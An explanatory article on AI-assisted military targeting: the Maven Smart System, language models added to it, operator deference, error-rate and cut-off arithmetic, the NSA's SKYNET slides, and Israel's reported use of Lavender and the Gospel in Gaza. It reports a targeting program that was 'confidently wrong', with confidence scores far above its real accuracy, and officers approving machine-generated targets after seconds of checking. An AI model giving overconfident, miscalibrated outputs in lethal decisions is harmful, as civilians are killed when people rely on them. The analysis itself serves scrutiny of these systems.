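# Automated targeting in military operations: human control, operator deference and tolerated error rates

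## What do automated targeting tools do, and where do people decide?

Automated targeting is the use of software to find people, places and objects that an armed force might attack, and to propose them to the officers who order strikes. The software searches satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted messages and other intelligence records for patterns that suggest enemy activity. It produces a list or map of candidates, which people then accept or reject.

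Armed forces have used computers for parts of this work for decades, but newer programs learn patterns from data and cover far more of the process. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) names Lavender and the Gospel, which Israel has used to recommend targets in Gaza, and Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which Ukraine uses to pool reports from battlefield sensors. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials said the Maven Smart System helped to pick out the most important of those targets and the weapons to use on them. One strike on the first day hit a school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children.

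### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, but leaves the decision to attack to a person. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. With a human "in the loop", no attack happens until a person approves it. A human "on the loop" supervises and can stop an attack that would otherwise go ahead. For example, a warship's close-in gun is an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop when it is set to fire automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it.

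Diplomats and scholars have argued mostly about autonomous weapons. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, think this focus has drawn attention away from software that is used earlier in the targeting process and may matter more. They are also wary of the word "support", because it implies that the software strengthens a person's judgement, while in some cases the software seems to weaken it.

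*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, classes it as a decision-support system. In May 2026, representatives of Palantir, which builds Maven, told the defence publisher Janes that an operator can approve a target and the software can make all the remaining connections between sensor and weapon (Rozouvan, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). In one example, the software sent a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot had only to release the missile. Palantir's head of UK defence work said that a human stays in the loop and that the platform can adapt to how far a military wants to automate, within the law. So one or two human acts separate this arrangement from an autonomous weapon, and keeping them depends more on the armed force's choice than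 on the limits of the technology.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone footage with computer vision, meaning programs that recognise objects in images. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. The project produced the Maven Smart System platform, which had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

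Drones and satellites record much more than analysts can watch, and the platform addresses that problem. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites a satellite company's technology chief, who estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's images. It also includes an account from Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, who said that before such software his people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

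### The targeting cycle, step by step

*Joint Publication 3-60*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, divides targeting into formal phases. In the first, a commander sets the objectives that attacks should serve. The manual also separates planned targets, which staff may study for weeks, from targets of opportunity, which appear during operations and leave much less time. Both kinds go through roughly the same steps.

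**Collecting data.** People decide where to send drones and which feeds to connect. Software then gathers the feeds on one map. In 2024 the Maven installation at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. CSIS's industry contacts say the number has grown a good deal since.

**Finding and identifying.** Computer-vision programs scan the images and draw a yellow box on the screen around each possible target. An analyst is supposed to confirm or correct the label, but how well anyone can do that depends on the kind of program. Nadibaidze and colleagues contrast older rule-based software, which always gives the same output for the same input, with learning systems. An officer can recompute an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, but nobody can work out by hand why a neural network labelled a blurred shape as a missile launcher, so the analyst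 has to look at the image afresh or find other evidence. Soldiers told Probasco that one algorithm's performance had dropped as the weather changed, and that they worked with the developers to improve it.

In the **nominating** stage, an analyst proposes a candidate for the target list. Maven users can select a detection on the map and carry it into the next stage without changing systems. Klare reports that commanders can also have the software generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. The software affects which candidates people look at first and which they may never reach.

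**Checking the law and estimating civilian harm.** The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01*, the US standard for developing targets, treats vetting and validation as separate tasks. Vetting tests whether the intelligence is right. Validation tests whether an attack would be lawful and serve the commander's objectives. The law of armed conflict supplies the main tests:

- Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, and never at civilians or civilian objects.
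- Precautions require them to do everything feasible to verify targets and to limit civilian harm.
- Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

Software can show where civilians live, model how far a blast will reach, and compare a proposed target with a no-strike list. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), provides for a no-strike list of entities that the alliance's governing council has designated as protected. Germany stated for the record that an entity can be listed for policy reasons alone, so attacking it is not always unlawful. Checking a target against a list is only as reliable as the records it uses, and US maps had not shown that the Minab school was no longer part of a military base. People still weigh civilian lives against military advantage, usually with a lawyer's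 advice. Palantir's list of Maven's basic functions, which is not meant to be exhaustive, includes target management and computer vision but not legal review.

**Matching a weapon.** Maven proposes and ranks aircraft, artillery or other units that could carry out the strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, then picks one.

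**Approving.** The request goes up the chain of command to an officer with authority to order the strike. Maven transmits the request and stores the officer's answer. People usually mean this step when they say that a human decides.

**Striking.** A crew or firing unit carries out the order. Some crews can see the target and call off the attack, but a team that launches a cruise missile from hundreds of kilometres away generally cannot. NATO members disagree about how late the final identification has to come. Italy stated in a reservation to the alliance's doctrine that dynamic targeting, which deals with targets as they appear, is the only kind in which identification always belongs in the execution phase. On that view, the identification of a planned target can be complete well before anyone fires, and it can be out of date by then.

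After a strike, analysts study images of the damage and decide whether to strike again. According to Klare, Maven can now review damage reports and produce new target lists from them within minutes. An error in a damage report can therefore carry over into the next target list.

### What language models add

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reached Maven in late 2024, when Palantir connected it to Anthropic's Claude model. A language model can work with text and with the labels that computer vision produces from images, so an analyst can ask a question in plain English and get back a summary or several possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, said such models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. Palantir's documents, which CSIS reviewed, describe tools for analysing uploaded files, building assistants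 and creating new functions without writing code. An anonymous official credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS's account cites no published test to support either number.

Summaries written by a model are harder for an analyst to check than objects marked in an image. A yellow box around a truck shows the analyst where to look. To find what the model left out or got wrong in a paragraph summarising forty reports, the analyst would have to read all forty.

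The model inside Maven has also changed. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon barred its products. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) cited a source saying Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, who said Maven had finished the switch by September. He said its users had moved to ChatGPT and Grok and found Grok much faster. Users can easily notice speed, but different models also make different mistakes, so any measurement of Maven's accuracy with Anthropic's Claude would need repeating with each replacement.

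### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known figure about Maven comes from Probasco, who reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. The corps did this in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Staff in an exercise don't have to work out whether civilians are still in a building. The comparison also gives no accuracy figure for either cell, so it supports a claim about labour but not about error rates. Kahn and colleagues, citing Probasco, write of a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the hundredfold difference in her comparison is in headcount.

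Army leaders told Probasco's team that they wanted to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. If all 20 members of the cell did nothing but decide, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports a claim by Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming eight-hour working days, that cuts the labour per strike from about four hours to 14 seconds. Sankar has a commercial interest in the claim, and he was talking about planning, so other staff may have spent far longer checking each target beforehand. He also denies that AI picks the targets. But a planner with 14 seconds per strike has to rely on the earlier work without checking it.

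### What the approver does not see

That earlier work may consist largely of machine outputs. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, follows a fictional strike from start to finish. A program scanning satellite images flags trucks at a disused community centre, and the army begins to track every phone that enters. One phone sends a text in a dialect the analyst cannot read. The duty translator is away, so the analyst relies on a machine translation, and the words "launching soon" set off an emergency protocol. Registration data tie the phone to a 30-year-old man named Christo. Another program has analysed his posts, contacts and camera sightings, and scores him seven out of ten for how likely he is to belong to the enemy army. The attacking army counts anyone who scores seven or above as a member.

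The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score. Command quickly approves the resulting report and sends a drone. The drone's software labels the figures at the site as men of military age and the objects they carry as crates. The analyst then recommends a strike.

Airwars wrote the story to show what can go wrong, and it doesn't show how often this happens, but its structure is realistic enough. The recommendation rests on at least six machine outputs, yet an officer who reads only the report sees a single finding, that Christo is an enemy fighter. The outputs also don't fail independently. If the translation is wrong, it supplies false evidence and also starts the three-minute clock that keeps the analyst from discovering the mistake. Somebody chose seven as the cut-off long before Christo's phone entered the building. That choice determined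 how many people the army would treat as fighters, and the approval screen provides no opportunity to reconsider it.

The analyst might err through what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automation. This can mean following wrong advice (an error of commission) or missing something the machine did not flag (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had identified the plane correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

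Operator deference means that a reviewer accepts a machine's output with less checking than its reliability and the stakes warrant, whatever the cause. It is wider than the previous two terms, neither of which quite fits an analyst who doubts the score but confirms it because the three minutes are up. The cause may be misplaced trust, a deadline, an order or the lack of a translator. Training the analyst to be more sceptical would correct only misplaced trust.

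## What does an error rate of 10 percent mean?

An error rate of 10 percent could mean that a targeting tool misses a tenth of the enemy's fighters, that it marks a tenth of all civilians as fighters, or that a tenth of the people on its list are civilians. In a city with 30,000 fighters and 970,000 adult civilians, a tool that marks a tenth of the civilians as fighters would list 97,000 of them. If the tool instead finds most of the fighters and a tenth of its list is wrong, the list contains about 3,000 civilians. Press reports put the error rate of Israel's Lavender program at about 10 percent, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of the fighters, the civilians or the people on the list.

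### Right and wrong entries

A tool that sorts people into fighters and civilians can mark a fighter (a true positive), mark a civilian (a false positive), pass over a fighter (a false negative, or miss) or pass over a civilian (a true negative). Suppose the tool searches the city above and marks 90 percent of the fighters and 1 percent of the civilians. These rates are invented to illustrate how the outcomes relate.

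| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Civilians | 9,700 | 960,300 | 970,000 |
| Total | 36,700 | 963,300 | 1,000,000 |

The false-positive rate is the fraction of all civilians whom the tool marks, here 9,700 out of 970,000, or 1 percent. The wrong share of the list is the fraction of marked people who are civilians, here 9,700 out of 36,700, or 26 percent. An officer deciding on a strike needs the second figure, because the person is already on the list.

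Let *p* be the fraction of the population who are fighters, *d* the fraction of fighters the tool detects, and *f* the false-positive rate. Then:

wrong share = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

To reduce the share of marked people who are civilians to 10 percent while still finding 27,000 fighters, the tool could mark at most 3,000 civilians. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.31 percent.

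Developers usually measure *d* and *f* by testing a tool on a fixed set of labelled examples. The wrong share also depends on *p*, which statisticians call the base rate, and in wartime *p* is an estimate. The same tool would produce a list that was 42 percent wrong if the city actually held 15,000 fighters, and 79 percent wrong if it held 3,000.

Overall accuracy, the fraction of all people the tool classifies correctly, is even less informative. It is 98.7 percent in the example, but a program that marked nobody would still score 97 percent.

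### Who sets the cut-off?

Many tools produce a score, and someone has to set the cut-off, like the seven out of ten in Airwars' fictional strike. The table below uses the same invented city to show what other cut-offs might do. The row for seven repeats the example worked out above.

| Lowest score marked | Fighters detected | Civilians marked | Length of list | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
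| 9 | 60% | 0.1% | 18,970 | 5% |
| 8 | 80% | 0.3% | 26,910 | 11% |
| 7 | 90% | 1% | 36,700 | 26% |
| 6 | 95% | 3% | 57,600 | 51% |

Lowering the cut-off lengthens the list. It also raises the share of people wrongly included, provided that people with lower scores are less likely to be fighters, as they should be if the score is useful. Moving the cut-off from eight to seven adds 9,790 people, of whom 6,790, or 69 percent, are civilians. Someone who scored exactly seven is therefore probably a civilian, but a commander who hears that a quarter of the list is wrong might assume that each person on it is probably a fighter.

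The share of wrong targets therefore depends partly on the cut-off a commander chooses. Better software can improve the results in every row of the table, but the commander still sets the cut-off, and demand for more targets pushes it down. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says that armed forces currently use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Once staff have worked through the high-scoring names, lowering the cut-off is the quickest way to get more.

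Commanders may also tolerate different error rates in different places. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, says people in the US programme argued to her that in a war at sea they could use algorithms that detect a ship without identifying it, because civilian vessels would have had time to leave. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, she adds that a weapon that misses its target at sea hits water, while in a city it hits civilians.

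The base rate supports part of this. Suppose a closed zone contains 100 vessels, 90 of them hostile, and a tool marks 90 percent of the hostile vessels and 5 percent of the others. On average, it marks 81 vessels correctly and 0.5 wrongly, so less than 1 percent of its marks are wrong, even though its false-positive rate is five times that of the city tool. But this result depends on civilian ships having left the zone. If 200 fishing boats stayed because they never received the warning, the tool would mark ten of them on average.

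### SKYNET and the 55 million phones

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) is a set of leaked slides, dated June 2012, in which analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) described a search for al-Qaeda couriers. They had records for about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan, and a program compared 80 features of how each phone travelled and made calls. The program used a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees.

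The analysts had only seven known courier phones to test the program with. They held out each phone in turn, trained the program on the others, and checked whether it could pick out the held-out phone from randomly drawn Pakistani phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. With the cut-off set so that the program missed half of the couriers, it wrongly marked 0.18 percent of the other phones. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false-positive rate fell to 0.008 percent.

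Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that a false positive rate of 0.18 percent among 55 million phones would wrongly flag about 99,000. The improved rate would still wrongly flag 4,400. For those to make up only 10 percent of the list, it would also need 39,600 real courier phones. Since the program missed half of the courier phones, al-Qaeda would have needed about 79,000 of them in Pakistan. If it had 1,000, which still seems generous, about 90 percent of the list would have been wrong.

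These rates are shaky. The analysts measured false alarms on 100,000 random phones, so 0.008 percent is eight phones, and they measured misses on the phones of seven known couriers. A specialist quoted in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* thought the method good but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative. Another expert, quoted by ZME Science, warned that the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested the program on the records it learned from. The slides describe leaving each known courier out of the training data before testing on that courier, so this objection probably fails, but seven phones can't represent every kind of courier.

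The analysts also looked at the 500 highest-scoring phones and found that the agency was already monitoring 21 of them. A random selection of 500 would have contained fewer than one on average, so the program had found a real pattern. But the other 479 phones might have belonged to anyone, and the agency's interest in the 21 doesn't prove that their owners were couriers. The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to a man who worked for Al Jazeera, whom the analysts also listed as a member of al-Qaeda. A reporter who travels to interview militants could have phone records much like a courier's, whatever his loyalties.

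The SKYNET slides show how a program can be many times better than chance, with a false-positive rate close to zero, and still produce a list that is mostly wrong. None of this shows that anyone ordered a strike because of a SKYNET score. Popular Science cautioned that the slides were already old and that the NSA might have refined the program or dropped it. A strike list would also need far more evidence than a travel pattern.

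### What counts as a mistake?

If a program labels an object as a tank, someone can later check whether it was one. Membership of an armed group is harder to check, because the group may include cooks, paymasters, police officers and people who helped once under pressure. Suppose investigators review 1,000 entries on a list and find 850 armed fighters, 50 civilian employees of the organisation and 100 people with no connection to it. The error rate is 10 percent if they count the employees as members and 15 percent if they don't. An armed force can therefore report a lower error rate by defining membership more broadly, so that more of the people it kills count as correct targets.

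The people who judge the test may also rely on the same intelligence as the people who labelled the training data. A high score then shows only that the program's output matches the analysts' judgments, which could still be wrong.

Even a correct detection can lead to a wrong strike. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were labourers driving home from an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. The detection would count as a success in an image-recognition test because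 there was a vehicle, even though, if Barakat's account is true, it helped to kill two civilians.

### Published accuracy figures

Most public figures for Maven concern image recognition. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a figure of about 80 percent for people, vehicles and types of building, a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. Analysts in Somalia had a worse experience with the early algorithms. Manson told Hendrix that the software picked up everything in view, and that its labels flickered on and off because it assessed each video frame separately. The analysts soon stopped using it. After a specialist helped them adjust it, the software spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen.

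Results from one setting often fail to carry over to another. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental program that performed well on the kind of data it was trained on, from a sensor viewing a single missile at a slant. When testers gave it images of several missiles from a sensor looking almost straight down, it was right about 25 percent of the time, though its confidence scores implied 90 percent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the test in 2021, called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. A cut-off of 90 percent confidence would have given a commander little protection against errors, because the scores no longer reflected the program's accuracy as they had in training.

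Armed forces have more satellite pictures of deserts than close views of a rival's missiles, and they can't easily collect more of those close views before a war. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's algorithms were poorly adapted to snow and to tanks, according to Manson. American staff gathered new images and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight. So the problem can be fixed, sometimes quickly, if someone notices it and has new data to train on.

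The most detailed comparison of Maven with human analysts dates from 2024. In tests that Bloomberg reported, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that reporting, adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate dropped elsewhere. These figures are out of date because the models have changed. They also don't include how often the software flagged something harmless, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of a target list is wrong.

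Officials have since said more about speed. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs Maven's image recognition. In a May 2025 speech, its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said nothing in targeting was more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). He then named the speed of the software's conclusions as the best measure of the year and reported an 80 percent improvement in its time lag. He also announced that the agency had accredited two models under a new standard. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven as distinguishing objects "with high accuracy". The agency handles millions of detections a day. If 1 percent of one million were wrong, analysts would have 10,000 false labels to catch.

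In 2025 the US Air Force tested how well software could plan attacks, in a series of experiments called DASH. One round asked crews to match weapons to targets that the scenario had already identified. Major General Robert Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the officers took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's options were not workable. It might, for example, propose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. The Department of War reported that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

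In the next round, the best tool produced workable plans 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people, who took around 19 minutes. These figures come from the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Breaking Defense (2026) also reports that at least one algorithm made fewer errors than the humans. This is good evidence that software can now beat officers at a demanding planning task. But the Air Force compared the best of several tools with typical human performance, and staff added weather effects by hand because the simulation could not fully include them. A plan for attacking a building can also be workable even if the building is not a lawful target.

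Recognition tests can also miss errors that come from old records. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* connects the Minab strike with ageing databases. More accurate image recognition would not correct an outdated entry unless someone also used it to check the records.

### What a reviewer changes

Human review lowers the share of wrong entries only if the reviewer rejects wrong entries at a higher rate than right ones. Suppose the tool proposes 1,000 people, of whom 100 are civilians and 900 are fighters. A reviewer who rejects half of the civilians and 5 percent of the fighters approves 50 civilians and 855 fighters, so 5.5 percent of the approvals are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 5 percent of both groups approves 95 civilians and 855 fighters, so 10 percent of the approvals are wrong, the same share as without review.

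If *w* is the wrong share before review, *a* the fraction of wrong entries that the reviewer rejects, and *b* the fraction of right entries that the reviewer rejects, then:

wrong share after review = *w*(1 − *a*) / [*w*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *b*)]

When *a* equals *b*, they cancel out, so the number of rejections is poor evidence of careful review. The first reviewer above rejects 95 of the 1,000 entries. Someone who crossed out every tenth name without reading it would reject 100 without making the list more accurate. To reduce the share of wrong entries to 1 percent while losing only 5 percent of the right ones, a reviewer would have to catch 91 percent of the wrong ones.

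The number of errors a reviewer can catch depends on the evidence the reviewer sees. The analyst in Airwars' story could open the items behind Christo's score. About 30 percent of his Facebook contacts belonged to the enemy army, he had called its members six times in two weeks, and cameras had tracked him near one of its bases three times. All of this could be accurate even if Christo were a baker who delivers bread to the base. Even a sceptical analyst with plenty of time will tend to agree with the score after rereading these items, because nothing on the screen distinguishes the baker from a soldier.

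If 40 of the 100 wrong entries contain a visible mistake, such as a mistranslated message, and the other 60 rest on misleading data, a good reviewer might catch 90 percent of the visible mistakes and 5 percent of the others, or 39 in all. If the reviewer also rejects 5 percent of the right entries, 6.7 percent of the approvals are wrong. A second, equally good reviewer who sees the same screen would catch only about six more wrongly listed civilians, because few visible mistakes remain, and the wrong share would fall only to 6.3 percent. If the two reviewers' errors were independent, it would fall to 4.4 percent.

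Checking a target against a source that the tool did not use, such as a new image, a translator who speaks the dialect or someone who knows the street, can help more than adding another reviewer. The Decoder cites targeting experts who hope that automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. Such a check is useful only where the public map is newer or better than the military one, but at least its errors have a different origin.

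Independent checks take time, and the volume of proposals has grown. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's figures for Maven, which could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 afterwards. These figures are capacities, not strike counts, and nobody has published an error rate for them. If, for illustration, 10 percent of the targets were wrong, reviewers who caught half of the errors would approve 50 wrong targets a day at the lower volume and 250 at the higher. But if the same staff handled all 5,000, they would have a fifth of the time for each target. If they then caught only 5 percent of the errors, they would approve 475 wrong targets a day, more than nine times as many as at the lower volume, even though the tool's error rate was still 10 percent.

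## What is known about Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza?

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli military had used a program of that name to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Abraham's main evidence was the testimony of six intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023 and had worked with the software themselves. He doesn't name them, and he identifies several only by a letter. At least two of the people he quotes defended the use of the program, so the testimony doesn't come only from its critics. Still, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders can't fully judge such claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

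### What the three programs reportedly did

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposed buildings and other physical sites as targets. Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'*, a summary of a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, describes hundreds of predictive algorithms that searched a store of intelligence for tunnels, rockets and other infrastructure. A military source told the Post that the system's image recognition helped soldiers notice slight changes in the ground where someone had buried a launcher, and that a week's work now took 30 minutes. Analysts reviewed the proposals, and senior officers approved them for the military's bank of targets. When the military ran low on targets compiled before the war, it used the Gospel to produce hundreds more.

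Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an essay that accuses Israel of genocide, cites a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. The total doesn't separate targets the software proposed from those analysts found unaided, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the Gospel.

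Abraham's sources said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The system learned from data on known members and looked for similar patterns in the rest of the population. Abraham takes examples of such patterns from a 2021 book by the then commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. They include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The commander doesn't name Lavender in the book, but argues for a machine of this type because people are a "bottleneck" in producing targets. Many civilians also move house and change phones in a war that displaces most of a population.

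The third program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people whom officers had entered into it and alerted a targeting officer when one of them came home. The air force could then bomb the house. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and that senior officers did not make such decisions. Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed these three tools and a fourth, which tracked mobile phones so that the military could monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza.

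### From a sample to a strike

Before the war, an officer who wanted to have someone killed at home had to complete a process called "incrimination". The officer cross-checked the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, found his address and contact details, and established when he was home. The list of these targets held a few dozen people. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, Abraham's sources said, the military decided to treat every member of the wing as this kind of target, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members, and its staff could not incriminate tens of thousands of people by hand.

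About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged 90 percent of the selections correct. The other 10 percent is the share of selected people who were misidentified, not the false-positive rate, which is the share of all non-militants whom Lavender wrongly selected.

The estimate is also rough. If staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, sampling error alone would leave a plausible range of about 7 to 14 percent. A bigger problem is that it is unclear what staff counted as correct. Abraham writes in one place that the sample tested "affiliation with Hamas", and in another that the remaining 10 percent did not belong to its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer might be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. A source who had worked with Lavender's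 data scientists said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data.

After checking the sample, the military authorised officers to rely on the list. The sources said their superiors in effect asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order, and did not require them to find out why it had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. At its peak the program marked 37,000 people, most of them junior. Abraham does not say how many of them the air force attacked.

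B., a senior officer, said the number of people marked changed all the time with the rating cut-off. On days when the military ran out of people with high enough ratings, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times a broader definition of a Hamas operative also included police officers and civil defence staff. Lower cut-offs raise the share of people marked in error, so the number marked in error could have been considerably higher than 3,700, which is 10 percent of 37,000.

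An officer then checked each person. B. said that officers made fuller checks at first, but later confirmed only that the target was a man, because the military wings have no women. He could tell this from a voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and felt that he had "zero added value as a human". The check would have caught an error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to a son or brother, and B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind.

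The remaining decisions concerned the weapon and the other people in the house. Three sources said that the military used only unguided bombs against junior targets, to save expensive guided ones, and that this usually meant destroying the whole house. Officers compared the expected civilian deaths with a casualty threshold, the number up to which they could approve a strike at their level of command. Abraham's sources gave these figures:

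| Target | Civilian deaths that officers could accept, according to the sources |
|---|---|
| Junior militants before the war | None |
| Junior militants in the first weeks | Up to 15, according to one source, or 20, according to another |
| Junior militants after the first week | Five for a time, then a higher number again |
| Battalion and brigade commanders | More than 100 on several occasions |
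| Ayman Nofal, commander of Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade | About 300 |

For comparison, Abraham cites Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the campaign against the Islamic State. Gersten said the equivalent number was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

How well a threshold limits harm depends on how accurately officers count the people inside a building. According to the legal website Just Security, officers compared phone and Wi-Fi use in a neighbourhood with pre-war levels and assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as the neighbourhood. If half the neighbourhood had left, they counted a building that usually housed ten people as housing five. The military typically did not watch the building to see who was there.

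But families tend to leave or stay together, so such a building might well hold ten people or nobody. A signal that the father has just come home makes ten more likely, but the neighbourhood average doesn't reflect that signal. With a threshold of five, officers could approve the strike with ten people inside. Abraham also reports that bombs destroyed a house after the target had left, because nobody had verified in real time that he was there.

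### Deference as the procedure

B. mostly describes a tolerated error rate. His superiors had a measured error rate of 10 percent, accepted it for junior targets and dropped the checks that might have caught the errors. This differs from automation bias, in which an analyst trusts Lavender more than its record justifies. One source said that mistakes "were treated statistically", so an officer could approve a target without knowing whether Lavender had identified that person correctly. Another defended the policy, saying that only a senior commander was worth an intelligence officer's time and that in war one accepts the risk of attacking the wrong junior man.

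Making officers more sceptical would have changed little under such a procedure, because even a reviewer who doubted every name could not have told a militant from his brother by listening to a voice. An officer can also distrust the software and still routinely approve its output. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract of an experiment in which Israeli personnel leaned towards rejecting an algorithm's advice, but participants are free to reject advice in a way that B. says he was not.

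Individual trust still played a part. B. said that the short check became the protocol after officers saw that Lavender was usually right. He also said that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a reason to limit grieving soldiers' influence on who gets marked, but it doesn't explain why nobody looked at the evidence afterwards.

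An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also distinguishes how decision-support systems shape human responses to recommendations from how they increase the scale and speed of attacks. The officers describe both effects. C. said he didn't care when someone called off a strike, because another 36,000 targets were waiting. With so many targets, little was lost by rejecting any one of them, which might have encouraged careful review, but B. said his superiors shouted for more targets.

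### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies the central claims. It told the Guardian, which reported on the same testimony, that Lavender "is not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources about members of armed groups. The IDF said the database is not a list of confirmed members whom the military may attack. It also denies using AI to identify militants or to predict who is one.

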